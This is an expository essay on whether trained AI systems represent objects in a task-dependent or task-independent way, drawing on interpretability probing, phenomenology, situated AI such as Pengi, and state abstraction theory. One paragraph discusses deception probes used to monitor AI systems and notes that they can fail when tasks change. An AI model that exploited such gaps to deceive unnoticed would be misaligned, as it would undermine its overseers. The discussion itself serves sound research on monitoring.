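# Whether AI systems represent objects through their use in tasks or independently of it

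## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI system that answers questions about a story, plays a board game or directs a robot arm has to keep track of objects. It does so with internal representations, which are patterns of activity inside the trained system that carry information about something and may guide what the system does. The question is how far these representations depend on the system's task. One view is that the task determines what the system registers about an object, and the other is that a system can hold a description of the object that many different tasks could use.

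A task from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. A language model reads a short text about seven numbered boxes. In one example, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, the clock and the jar in Box 2, and a television, a brain, a book and a pin in Boxes 3 to 6. The text then gives instructions to put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2, and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The model must then state what Box 1 contains.

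A system reading this text could record where each object is: apple, peach and watch in Box 1, clock in Box 2, and so on. Or it could record only how many objects each box holds (0, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The counts can be worked out from the locations but not the reverse, because 6,720 different arrangements of the eight objects produce the same counts. A system that records the locations can therefore say how full each box is, and also where the watch is, whether the peach and the apple share a box, and what a robot would find in Box 4. One that records only the counts can answer only questions about number.

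If training rewarded the system only for counting, it would only need to track the number of objects in each box. It could add one to Box 1 and subtract one from Box 2 without using the objects' names, because every instruction mentions the boxes concerned. But if the instruction were "move the apple to Box 1", with no mention of where the apple was, the system would need to know the apple's location to update the counts. The information it needs therefore depends on the form of the input as well as on the question.

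### How a network holds and acquires information

A neural network processes numbers in a series of layers. Text enters as numbers, each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and the last list determines the output. Researchers call the lists in between activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which explains to general readers a tool that puts activations into words, compares activations to neural activity in the brain. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, often thousands.

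A network can represent "the apple is in Box 1" across several entries of its activations. Many researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space, that concepts combine by adding their vectors, and that a concept's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. If so, researchers can read a concept off the activations by taking a weighted sum of their entries. In a toy network with three entries per layer, the sum might be twice the first entry minus the third, with a high value whenever the apple is in Box 1 and a low one otherwise. The weak form of the hypothesis is that some concepts work this way, and the strong form is that all do. Sharkey and colleagues regard the strong form as false for some models.

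The network learns these directions during training. Developers choose a training objective, which gives the network's outputs a numerical score, and a procedure then adjusts the network's internal weights in small steps over many examples to improve that score. Because the score depends only on outputs, training tends to strengthen patterns of activity that improve them and does not directly encourage patterns that have no effect on them.

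Training a system that acts shapes its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the task g and the history h of what the system has observed and done so far. A reward r_g(s, a) is a number that measures progress on task g when the system takes action a in state s, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A robot that must fetch the apple might earn 1 for opening the right box and 0 for opening any other. The reward has the subscript g because the same action on the same boxes can earn different rewards under different tasks.

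Language models are usually trained first to predict the next token instead, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the objective penalises it by −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. This formula doesn't refer to objects such as boxes or apples, but the training text describes many events, actions and their consequences, and Zhu suggests that learning to predict it may produce implicit representations of the world.

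A world model is an internal model of how the environment's states follow one another, including after the system's own actions. It can be written as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. A world model predicts the result of the move a policy selects, for example that Box 0 will hold one object fewer and Box 1 one more. Definitions vary in strictness. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a model of the hidden state, of how observations arise from it and of what actions do to it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only a simple mapping from the activations to some aspect of the world's present state. The list of locations meets this looser definition, but under the stricter one it is only the state on which a world model would operate.

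### Reading a representation and testing it

To find out what information a network's activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given fact from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard procedure. A model f maps an input x to an output y. Researchers run f on many inputs, collect the activations at some layer, label each with the property z that interests them, and train a separate classifier g, the probe, to predict z from the activations. For the boxes, z could be the apple's location and g a weighted sum of the kind described above. If g predicts z accurately on texts it was not trained on, the activations carry information about where the apple is.

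A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information it finds. The probe is trained separately, after the model, and as Belinkov points out, its training does not involve the model's own output y. Li and colleagues describe a simple case in which the activations are split into two parts. One part holds a perfect record of the world, and the rest of the network reads only the other. A probe would find the record even though it had no effect on the model's output. This could easily happen in practice, because a probe has thousands of activation entries to weigh, and some weighted sum of them is likely to pick out some simple fact about the world.

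A probe may also score well by memorising its labels instead of finding information in the network. Belinkov describes a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. This corrects for memorising but doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. A representation is inert if a probe can read it but it plays no causal part in the behaviour under study. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, although a person navigating by the map doesn't use that information.

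Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. They may copy activations from one run of the network into another, which they call patching, or add a concept's vector during a run, which they call steering. With the boxes, they could alter the activations so that the probe reads "Box 4" for the apple, then let the network continue. If the network then lists the apple among the contents of Box 4 and leaves the peach and the watch in Box 1, it was using the record.

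*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places probing and intervention on different rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. A probe establishes an association, while an intervention establishes an effect, but only under the conditions tested. If editing one layer makes a chatbot refuse a set of harmful requests, that does not show that the layer is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the edit would work against a new kind of attack. Likewise, a record of an object that guides one task may go unused in another.

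### The two positions

A representation is task-derived if the system's training task or current task explains the representation's distinctions, format or range of use. It is free-standing if it describes an object without reference to any single task and the system can use it for tasks that had no part in forming it.

The argument for expecting task-derived representations starts from the training objective. Training scores outputs, so representing a distinction that never affects an output uses capacity without improving the score. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses a formal version of this idea, the information bottleneck principle, on which the best representation for a task keeps all the task-relevant information in the input and nothing else. For counting, that would be the seven numbers. The paper's example is a rat in a maze, which has no use for detailed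 information about the texture of the walls because texture makes no difference to it on its way to the food. A body can further reduce what a system needs to represent. For example, a robot whose legs can handle any ground has little need to represent the ground.

The opposing argument is that one representation of objects can serve many tasks. A system that must locate the apple, count, fetch and predict could keep a separate record for each task, or it could record locations and derive the rest from them. Zhu holds that a generalist agent should acquire reusable knowledge about objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions, and adapt it to each case, instead of learning a new model for every environment and task. Tasks also change. If the rat later wants to climb out of the maze, wall texture matters, and the rat would have to explore again if it had not recorded it. The representation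 does not have to be complete, and Zhu says that a world model can leave out much of its environment.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a task. Baker and colleagues note that running a maze is a special case of finding food, which is a special case of staying alive. Next-token prediction is also a task, and it is so broad that it may reward keeping a full list of locations. A defender of the task-derived view can therefore count every representation as task-derived, but then the view no longer rules anything out. The free-standing view has the reverse problem, because almost any record serves some further task. Even the bare counts show which box is fullest. Neither view can be tested until somebody names the task and says in what respect the representation depends on it.

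### Four ways to depend on a task

One respect is origin, or whether the pattern would have formed under a different objective. Li and colleagues offer two checks. The first is whether the required output already contains the fact. If it does, as when developers train a network to announce every object's location, a representation of the fact is "almost forced by the task". The second is whether a simple readout can get the fact straight from the input, as it could if each text about the boxes ended with a full inventory. If it can, finding the fact in the network does not show that training produced the representation.

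The distinctions a representation keeps are a separate matter. They are the differences between situations that change the system's internal state. The counts group 6,720 arrangements together, which researchers in reinforcement learning call a state abstraction. Tang and colleagues contrast a model that builds up a record of all the boxes as it reads with one that waits until it reads the question, then gathers only what concerns the box asked about. The second is an intermediate case, because it keeps the objects' names but leaves out the other six boxes.

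Two systems can keep the same distinctions but differ in format. One might list facts by object (apple: Box 1) and the other by box (Box 1: apple, peach, watch). Each list converts into the other without loss, but finding the apple takes one look-up in the first and a search through the second. The standard example in neuroscience is the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that takes much more processing to extract. Whether a format is usable also depends on the reader, as Baker and colleagues stress with the example of an encrypted file and its key. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle, the internal pattern that carries the content, and the content, which is what the pattern is about. Format is a property of the vehicle and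 the distinctions a system keeps are part of the content, though what gives a vehicle its content is disputed.

The last concept is the range of tasks that a representation can serve. Its distinctions, its format and the network's connections all limit this range. A record in one part of a network is useless to another part that it cannot influence. Li and colleagues allow for "local" world models, which explain a network's behaviour in some situations but have no bearing on it in others.

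A record's origin, content and range of use can differ in how closely they are tied to one task. Suppose a system is trained only to count, on texts that leave out where a moved object was. Its record of locations exists entirely because of counting, yet it contains far more than the counts and could in principle be used to answer where the watch is. If only the counting mechanism uses the record, its range is still a single task. Conversely, a language model trained on text of every kind might assemble only the contents of one box, at the moment it is asked. Its record would be narrow even though its training objective was about as general as objectives get.

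This question matters to anyone who wants to rely on a concept found in one setting when the system is working in another. Developers hope to monitor AI systems by probing for signs of deception. Suppose they train a probe on role-played lies. If the system represents deception in the same way across tasks, the probe should also respond to a false financial report. If the representation differs by task, the probe may miss the report. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, warn that such probes can fail when the data change. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, advise organisations to match probes to specific threats instead of searching for a universal detector. Steering also requires the network to use the concept in the new setting, not just represent it. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where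 a probe reads a concept accurately but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

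## Practical and detached representation in philosophy

Philosophers have long disagreed about how people relate to the objects around them. Some hold that people first encounter things by using them, and come to describe them as objects with properties only when they step back from the work. Others hold that people can perceive or think about an object as a thing in its own right without having practical skill with it. AI researchers drew several of their concepts for internal representations from this dispute, and based at least one working program on it.

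### Objects met in use

The classic statement of the practical view is *Being and Time* (1927), by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In its best-known example, Heidegger argues that "the less we just stare at the hammer-Thing", and the more we pick it up and use it, the more we encounter it as what it is, a piece of equipment. He calls this way of being readiness-to-hand, and says that no amount of looking at a thing's outward appearance can reveal it. He contrasts this with presence-at-hand, the way of being of a material thing that has spatial and causal properties and exists independently of what people do. Ready-to-hand things also depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* gives the example of a fountain pen, which directs its user to the paper, the desk and the chair.

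The sentence "the hammer is heavy" can express either relation. Heidegger points out that during work it means the hammer takes force to handle. When it describes a body with mass, it means the hammer presses on whatever lies beneath it and falls without support. Nothing can be too heavy in this second sense, because "too heavy" compares the hammer with a job. Similarly, a tool has a place among other equipment, whereas Heidegger says a present-at-hand thing has only a position, a point in space like any other.

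Detachment often begins when something goes wrong. In Heidegger's account, a person briefly notices a broken hammer's physical properties, then sees it as something to repair, which is still a practical matter. The common summary that a broken hammer turns into a mere object oversimplifies this account. For Heidegger, the tools on the bench look like mere objects only when a tool needed for the work is missing. He also does not think that the hammer is really a neutral object to which people add a use.

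The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned these ideas against symbolic AI, the approach that dominated the field's early decades, in which programmers wrote facts as symbols, with rules for reasoning about them. As Dreyfus recounts in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a few million facts about objects and their functions to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the fact "used for hammering" leaves out nails, the point of building things and the skill of using a hammer. He thought the harder problem was knowing which facts matter in a given situation. When something in the world changes, a program must work out which of its stored facts still hold, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Minsky proposed "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that are normally relevant.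 Dreyfus argued that the program would need another frame to recognise which frame applied, and so on without end.

Dreyfus criticized designs that store facts first and look for the relevant ones afterwards. A neural network instead learns from examples what to respond to, and Dreyfus saw early on that this was important. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* quotes him as saying that neural networks seem to undermine the assumption that intelligent behaviour in a domain requires an abstract theory of it. With neural networks, programmers do not have to write such a theory, but Dreyfus's argument does not establish whether training leaves something like one inside the network.

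Dreyfus went further and denied that skilled activity involves representations at all. He said that someone absorbed in leaving a room experiences only the possibility of going out, not the door. He found a possible mechanism in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on smell in rabbits. On Freeman's model, activity in the rabbit's olfactory bulb settles into one of several stable patterns. The rabbit's past experience shapes these patterns, and learning a new smell alters all of them. According to Freeman, the pattern that a carrot produces responds to the carrot's significance for the rabbit and readies the animal to eat, but it does not represent the carrot, its smell or what to do with it.

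The term "practical representation" is a compromise that Heidegger and Dreyfus would not accept. Whether Freeman's patterns count as representations depends on the definition. They do in the broad sense that applies to neural networks, because they differ from smell to smell and affect what the rabbit does. Dreyfus's case is stronger against the idea that a brain infers what to do from stored descriptions than against internal states in general.

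### A program that tracks roles

At MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman built the compromise into a program that plays a video game without an explicit model of the game's world (*Pengi*, 1987). The player controls a penguin among bees and ice cubes. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube at it, and the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube at it.

A conventional program would give every bee and cube a name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61, record where each one is, and use that record to simulate possible moves. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls this objective representation. Pengi instead uses deictic representation, which picks things out by their relation to the player and their part in what the player is doing, as in the-bee-I-am-attacking and the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking. If the penguin stops attacking BEE-34 and starts on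 BEE-35, the program treats both as the-bee-I-am-attacking. It can therefore do the same things about either bee, without extra machinery for applying a general rule to a named individual.

Pengi's visual system can place markers on things on the screen and trace lines from them. When the penguin kicks a cube, one marker follows the cube. The visual system then traces a line from that marker in the direction the cube is moving and places a second marker on the first thing the line meets, which is what the cube will hit. A central system of logic gates, with no memory of its own, turns these results into joystick movements and button presses.

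This is enough to produce behaviour that looks planned. When no cube lines up with a bee, the penguin can kick one cube against another so that the first stops in line with the bee, then walk behind that cube and kick it again. Pengi stores no two-step plan for this. It makes the second kick because a cube is now in line with a bee, however the cube got there, and if another bee flies into range, the program can respond to that instead. Agre reports that Pengi played a little better than he did and won from time to time.

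Tracking objects by role can leave two roles of the same object unconnected, as Agre illustrates from daily life. He once put his coffee mug on a newspaper to stop it blowing away, then lifted the mug to drink, and the paper blew away. A friend of his used to visit the office water cooler either to drink or to wet a dry nose. When the company moved the cooler, the friend had no trouble going to the new spot when thirsty, but took a couple of weeks to stop going to the old one for his nose. A single record of the cooler's location, used for both errands, would have prevented the mistake.

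Dreyfus thought Pengi captured a point he had missed, that equipment in use is a "for-what" rather than a special class of object. But he objected that it followed fixed rules, learned nothing, and relied on its makers to decide in advance everything that could be relevant. Agre confirms that he and Chapman chose the entities by hand. Pengi therefore shows that role-based coding can support competent play in a small world that is always fully in view, but it gives no evidence that a learning system would arrive at the same coding.

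Defenders of symbolic AI questioned how much the program differed from their own approach. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) disputed the claim that symbolic theories cannot handle rapid interaction with a changing world. They used "symbol" broadly, for patterns that stand for something, so a marker on the bee under attack also counts as one. The reply is fair, but Agre's contrast still holds, because a symbol for a role preserves different distinctions from a symbol for an individual.

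### Describing and prescribing at once

Agre compared his entities with what the psychologist James Gibson called affordances. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), Gibson used the word for the actions that surroundings make possible for a particular animal. A handle affords grasping, and a ledge may afford sitting to an adult but not to a toddler. Gibson thought animals perceive affordances directly from the light that reaches them, without constructing an internal picture.

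Diving gannets fold their wings just before they hit the water. In 1981 the psychologists David Lee and Paul Reddish proposed that the birds time this by how fast the image of the surface expands. For something of size S at distance d, approached at a constant speed v, the visual angle is roughly S/d and grows at a rate of roughly Sv/d². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives d/v, the time left before contact. A diving gannet speeds up, so for it the ratio only approximates the time left. On this account, the bird doesn't need to know its height or speed, and couldn't work out either from the ratio alone.

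In *Being There* (1997), the philosopher Andy Clark kept the idea of internal representations but made them practical. His action-oriented representations describe a situation and also prescribe how to act in it. For example, a robot built by Maja Matarić followed walls and stored each landmark as a combination of its sensor readings and its own motion. This map directly controlled the robot's movements, without a separate planner. *Body Language Representation in Action*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes such representations as temporary motor maps, centred on the agent and fully determined by the action in question. Mandik's *Action-Oriented Representation* (2005) defines them as representations whose content includes commands for certain behaviours. Dreyfus rejected the idea in all its forms, and accused the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who had combined it with Heidegger's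 philosophy, of going back to the old symbolic AI.

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations both describe and direct. When a grocery list does not match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag if the list was for shopping, which directs, and in the list if it was an inventory, which describes. Pushmi-pullyu representations, named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, do both at once. For example, a hen calls when she finds food, and her chicks come. The call describes because it works properly only if there is food where the hen is, and it directs because its function is to bring the chicks there.

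Millikan argues that a representation that both describes and directs is simpler than a description plus a separate instruction. To use a pure description, an animal must combine it with a goal and work out what to do. If chicks responding to a hen's food call needed a belief that there was food by the hen, a desire to eat and an inference from the two, they would need far more cognitive processing than if the call led straight to movement. She therefore expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later, from states that both described and directed.

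Millikan's honeybee example shows where the idea becomes hard to apply. A returning bee's dance indicates where nectar is and sends other bees to it, and there is evidence that the dance makes them mark the spot on an internal map. Millikan argues that the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu representation if a bee only ever uses it to fly there for nectar. But she also notes that a bee does not respond to a dance indicating a place it knows from experience is in a large body of water. If so, the bee's knowledge of the place affects whether it goes, which looks more like consulting a description than obeying a signal.

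Clark accepted that action-oriented representation has limits. He thought a more neutral encoding would often be efficient when a creature needs the same information for many activities, or for an open-ended range of them. But he allowed that fast everyday action might still depend mostly on action-oriented states.

### The case for detached representation

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny asks what would make the neutral kind of representation worth having. He begins with simple detection systems, in which one cue triggers one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when it feels the puff of air from a striking toad. Such a system fails when the cue is unreliable, and predators, prey and rivals have reason to hide or fake cues. An animal does better if it can track the same feature through several cues, and it may also need to respond to that feature differently on different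 occasions. Sterelny calls a representation decoupled when its function is to track something in the world rather than to control any particular behaviour. For example, knowing where a leopard sleeps might affect where a monkey feeds, which path it takes and when it keeps quiet.

Sterelny's distinction concerns what follows from a representation, while one that Peter Gärdenfors drew in 1996 concerns what brings it about. A cued representation stands for something in the present situation or something that a recent situation triggered, and a detached representation stands for anything else. A cat that waits at the far side of a cupboard for a mouse that has just run behind it needs only a cued representation. A chimpanzee that prepares a stick before walking to a termite mound it cannot see needs a detached one. Whether a representation is cued or detached does not determine what the animal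 can do with it. The cat's representation of the mouse might support waiting, going round or giving up, while the chimpanzee might be able to think of absent sticks only when it wants termites.

Gareth Evans set a stricter condition for thought in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under his generality constraint, someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a concept of, and that b is F, for every other object b they can think about. The constraint covers only combinations that make sense, so it does not require anyone to be able to think that the number seven is asleep. By this standard, a system that can represent the apple as in Box 1 and the watch as in Box 4 should also be able to represent the apple as in Box 4.

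Agre's scheme fails Evans's constraint by design. The hyphens in Agre's names show that the tokens have no parts. He says that nothing in the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty indicates that it concerns the same cup as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-within-reach. Each can guide behaviour, but the system cannot separate a representation of the cup from either and combine it with a new property. Evans also gave practical abilities a role. He thought that hearing a sound as coming from the left partly consists in being disposed to act towards the left, and Agre praised his treatment of such cases. Evans's constraint applies to thoughts, and a creature could perceive and act without meeting it.

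Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) challenges the practical view most directly, arguing that perception represents bodies objectively without any earlier practical mastery of them. Burge starts from perceptual constancy. When a person backs away from a box, its image on the retina shrinks, and when the box turns, the image changes shape, but the person still sees a box of roughly constant size and shape. The visual system separates the box's properties from the effects of viewpoint. Scientific explanations of how it does so refer to sizes, shapes and bodies in the surroundings, and Burge takes these to be what perception represents. Many animals have perceptual constancies but no language or conception of an objective world, so he concludes that objective perception requires neither.

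Burge also separates accuracy from usefulness, because a perception can serve an animal's needs while representing the world incorrectly. An animal that flees from every moving shadow may survive by doing so, though most of the time there is no predator.

A defender of the practical view can accept most of this. An animal reaching for a box needs to perceive the box's real size, not the size of its retinal image, so constancy may exist because action requires it. Burge gives strong reasons to think that the content of perception need not include any use, but weaker reasons to think that the needs of action played no part in selecting which properties perception represents.

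### Infants and hidden objects

Developmental psychologists have had much the same dispute about infants. Jean Piaget argued in the 1930s that children build up the idea of a lasting object through their own actions. He observed that infants younger than about eight months do not search for a toy once it is covered with a cloth. Slightly older infants do search, but after finding the toy several times in one place, they often look there again even when they have just watched somebody hide it elsewhere. Piaget suggested that these infants do not yet separate the object from the action that used to produce it. Agre cited this work with approval because Piaget held that children come to see an object as independent of themselves by dealing with it in many different ways.

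Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested infants in 1985 without requiring them to search for hidden objects. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where the box would block it. In the other it continued through the full half-circle, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, which suggests that they represented the hidden box as still there and still solid. Baillargeon later reported the effect in some infants aged three and a half months, who have little skill in handling objects. Spelke concluded that infants start with some knowledge of objects, for example that objects hold together and move along continuous paths.

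The finding has critics. Susan Rivera and colleagues argued in 1999 that infants simply prefer to watch the larger movement, although the original researchers had found no such preference when nothing stood in the screen's path. Yuko Munakata and colleagues proposed in 1997 that an infant's memory of a hidden object strengthens gradually and can guide looking before it is strong enough to guide reaching. They taught seven-month-olds to retrieve a visible toy. The infants used the same action less often when the toy was hidden, so clumsiness alone does not explain the failure to search.

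If Munakata's account is right, the infant has a representation of the hidden toy that serves one activity but not yet another, so asking only whether the infant has a representation is too coarse. The evidence counts against Piaget's claim that manual skill comes first, but it does not show that infants begin with a record of objects that they can use in all their activities.

### Marks to look for in a machine

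Both philosophical views have implications that researchers could check in a trained system, including which distinctions the system keeps. If two bees trade places and each takes over the other's role, Pengi's central circuits receive the same input as before, while a program that tracked BEE-34 would register the change. Researchers could run a corresponding test on a network by swapping two objects that matter equally to the current task and checking whether the network's internal state still distinguishes them.

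Another question is whether the system encodes objects relative to itself. If researchers move a robot but leave an apple where it is, a state that encodes the apple as "to my left" should change, while one that encodes its position in the room should not. This distinction is close to Heidegger's contrast between a tool's place and a mere position, although a place in his sense also depends on the surrounding work.

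To test whether a state combines description with instruction, researchers must change the system's goal. Suppose a robot must fetch the apple on some occasions and avoid it on others, and researchers edit its internal record so that the apple appears to be in Box 4. If the record is a description, the edit should send the robot to Box 4 under the first goal and away from it under the second. If the record works like the hen's call, the edit should produce the same movement under both goals.

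The last criterion is whether the system can use the state in other tasks. Following the water cooler example, researchers can test this by teaching a system a new fact about an object during one task, then checking whether it uses the fact in another.

These marks can occur without one another, just as a record's origin, content and range can vary independently. "Two metres to my left" gives a position relative to the agent, but it can guide fetching, avoiding or pointing. A bee's map may record the nectar's position in the landscape but be used only for collecting nectar.

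Shakeri (2026) tries to apply Heidegger to machine learning in *The Metaphysics We Train*, but does not separate these marks. He discusses the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its attention mechanism, which calculates how much each token should draw on the others. He grants that attention appears to pick out what is relevant without Dreyfus's regress of frames, but argues that it operates only in the present-at-hand mode because it treats tokens as objects with measurable properties and calculates over them. This is an interpretation without experimental support. The inference is also weak, because Pengi ran on calculation too, in logic gates, and it tracked objects by their roles. Shakeri also describes attention as applying learned standards of relevance, which could just as well make its results depend on the task.

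His example of image generators that draw trousers with three legs has a similar problem. He takes the error to show that the model does not grasp trousers as something for a two-legged body to wear. But he attributes the error to the way these models assemble pictures from small patches that fit their neighbours, and a model that works this way could equally lack a detached description of the trousers' overall shape.

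## Which facts about objects a task requires

A network's task may or may not require a description of objects that is independent of their use. If the task is simple enough to write down in full, researchers can work out exactly which facts it requires. The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to act. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brings many earlier methods for ignoring irrelevant facts into one framework and sorts them by what information they preserve.

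### Three ways to group states

A Markov decision process (MDP) formally describes a decision problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a) for taking that action. It usually also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that reduces the weight of later rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so a state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

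The value of an action, written Q*(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The best action, π*(s), is the one with the highest Q*.

A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns every state to a group. How much information it loses depends on what two states must have in common before φ may put them together. The strictest condition considered here is that they agree on rewards and dynamics. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then for every action a and every group x:

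R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), where both sums run over the states s′ in x.

For any two states in the same group, each action earns the same reward and has the same chance of leading into any given group. A system that tracks only the groups can still predict which group comes next, so this dynamics grouping supports a world model.

The Q* grouping has a weaker condition, that Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a. A system that uses it can evaluate every action but may be unable to predict where an action leads. The π* grouping requires only that π*(s₁) = π*(s₂). A system that uses it can choose the best action but can't tell how much worse the alternatives are. States with the same rewards and dynamics also have the same Q* values, and states with the same Q* values have the same best action, so each weaker condition allows groups at least as large.

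### A key, a car and two boxes

Suppose an agent stands at box A or box B. It can carry a key but cannot move a car. It can pick up the key from the box in front of it, put the key into that box, or cross to the other box. Its task is to get the key into box B, which ends the episode. The agent loses one point for every action, including an attempt at something impossible, and there is no discounting.

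The agent can be in two places, the key in three (box A, box B or the agent's hand) and the car in two, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 states. The car's location never affects the reward or what happens to the key, so the dynamics grouping can ignore it, which leaves six. Once the key is in box B the episode is over wherever the agent stands, so two of those six merge. The largest groups that satisfy the condition are these five:

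| Agent | Key | States included | Points from here | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at A | in A | 2 | −3 | pick up |
| at B | in A | 2 | −4 | cross |
| at A | in hand | 2 | −2 | cross |
| at B | in hand | 2 | −1 | put down |
| anywhere | in B | 4 | 0 | none |

The Q* grouping is the same as the dynamics grouping here, because the five groups all have different values and so no two can have the same value for every action. In other problems the two groupings differ. For example, one state might give two points now and one on the next step, while another gives one now and two on the next. These states can have equal values, so the Q* grouping can merge them, but the dynamics grouping cannot because their immediate rewards differ.

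The π* grouping needs only four groups. An agent at B should cross to fetch the key when it is in A, and an agent at A holding the key should cross to deliver it. Because the best action is the same, the grouping merges these two situations into one state. In that state, the system need not encode whether it is holding the key, and it needs little more than the command to cross.

This merger depends on how the actions are defined. If the agent had the actions "go to A" and "go to B" instead of "cross", fetching and delivering would require different actions, and the π* grouping would also have five groups. What a system has to represent therefore depends on the form of its output as well as its input.

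Even the dynamics grouping omits the car, because it has to preserve only the dynamics that can affect the reward, though its name suggests a general description of the world. If the agent also earned points for reporting where the car is, the car's location would matter again. By this standard, all three groupings are derived from the task. Only the list of twelve states is independent of the reward, and even there somebody had to choose what to include, leaving out the key's colour, for example.

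### What the coarsest grouping gives up

Four groups are enough for an agent that already has the best action for each group and can detect which group it is in, but not for an agent that has to plan. Suppose the agent is at A with the key in front of it. Picking up the key leaves it at A with the key in hand, which belongs to the merged "cross" group. Crossing to B without the key puts it in the same group. Because both actions lose one point and lead to the same group, the planner rates them equally. An agent that always broke the tie by crossing would walk back and forth for ever.

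Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning over the groups yields the best possible behaviour with the dynamics and Q* groupings, but that in some problems it fails with the π* grouping. The same holds for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the values of actions from experience.

They illustrate this with a grid world described by two coordinates, a colour, and a counter. One action changes the colour, carries a penalty that depends on the current colour, and is never worth taking. A system needs both coordinates and the colour to preserve the value of every action, because the colour determines that penalty. It needs only the coordinates to preserve the best action and its value, and only one coordinate to preserve the best action alone. When the agent reuses these abstractions in a new grid world of the same kind, planning with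 the single coordinate gives a worse policy than necessary, while the other two abstractions still allow the best one. A representation that contains everything a trained system needs for its task can therefore contain too little for learning a closely related one.

The definitions also require exact equality, which is rare outside toy problems. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that exact groupings offer no savings in environments where no two situations are fully alike. They studied groupings that merge nearly equivalent situations, with a limited loss in performance. A trained network is probably closer to this case. It may keep a little information about the car, or blur a distinction that matters slightly.

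### World models that only need to get values right

State abstraction is about which situations a system may treat as the same. A related theory is about which mistakes a world model can make without harm. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman operator, the basic step in calculating how good a policy is. For a policy π and any function v that gives each state a number, the operator computes

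𝒯v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

which is the expected reward for the next action A plus the discounted number for the state S′ that follows. The policy supplies the action and the model supplies the reward and the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

A faulty model of the two boxes might have the car jump at random from one box to the other. If the functions ignore the car, this model is value equivalent to the correct one for every policy, so an agent could plan perfectly with it while being wrong about the car at every step.

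Adding policies or functions can only reduce the number of equivalent models, and with enough of them only the correct model remains. With 12 states and three actions, a transition model has 12 × 3 × 11 = 396 free numbers, because each combination of state and action has twelve probabilities that must sum to one. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound which implies that twelve linearly independent functions fix all 396 numbers if the policies cover all three actions. But functions that do not depend on the car can supply at most six of those twelve, because the agent and the key have only six possible arrangements. Training on values that concern only the key will therefore never determine how the agent's model treats the car, however long the training lasts.

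The practical argument for such models is that capacity is limited. A model that fits all observed transitions as closely as it can may get the important values wrong, even when a model of the same size could have got them right. Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on small problems, including moving between four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when the models had the least capacity.

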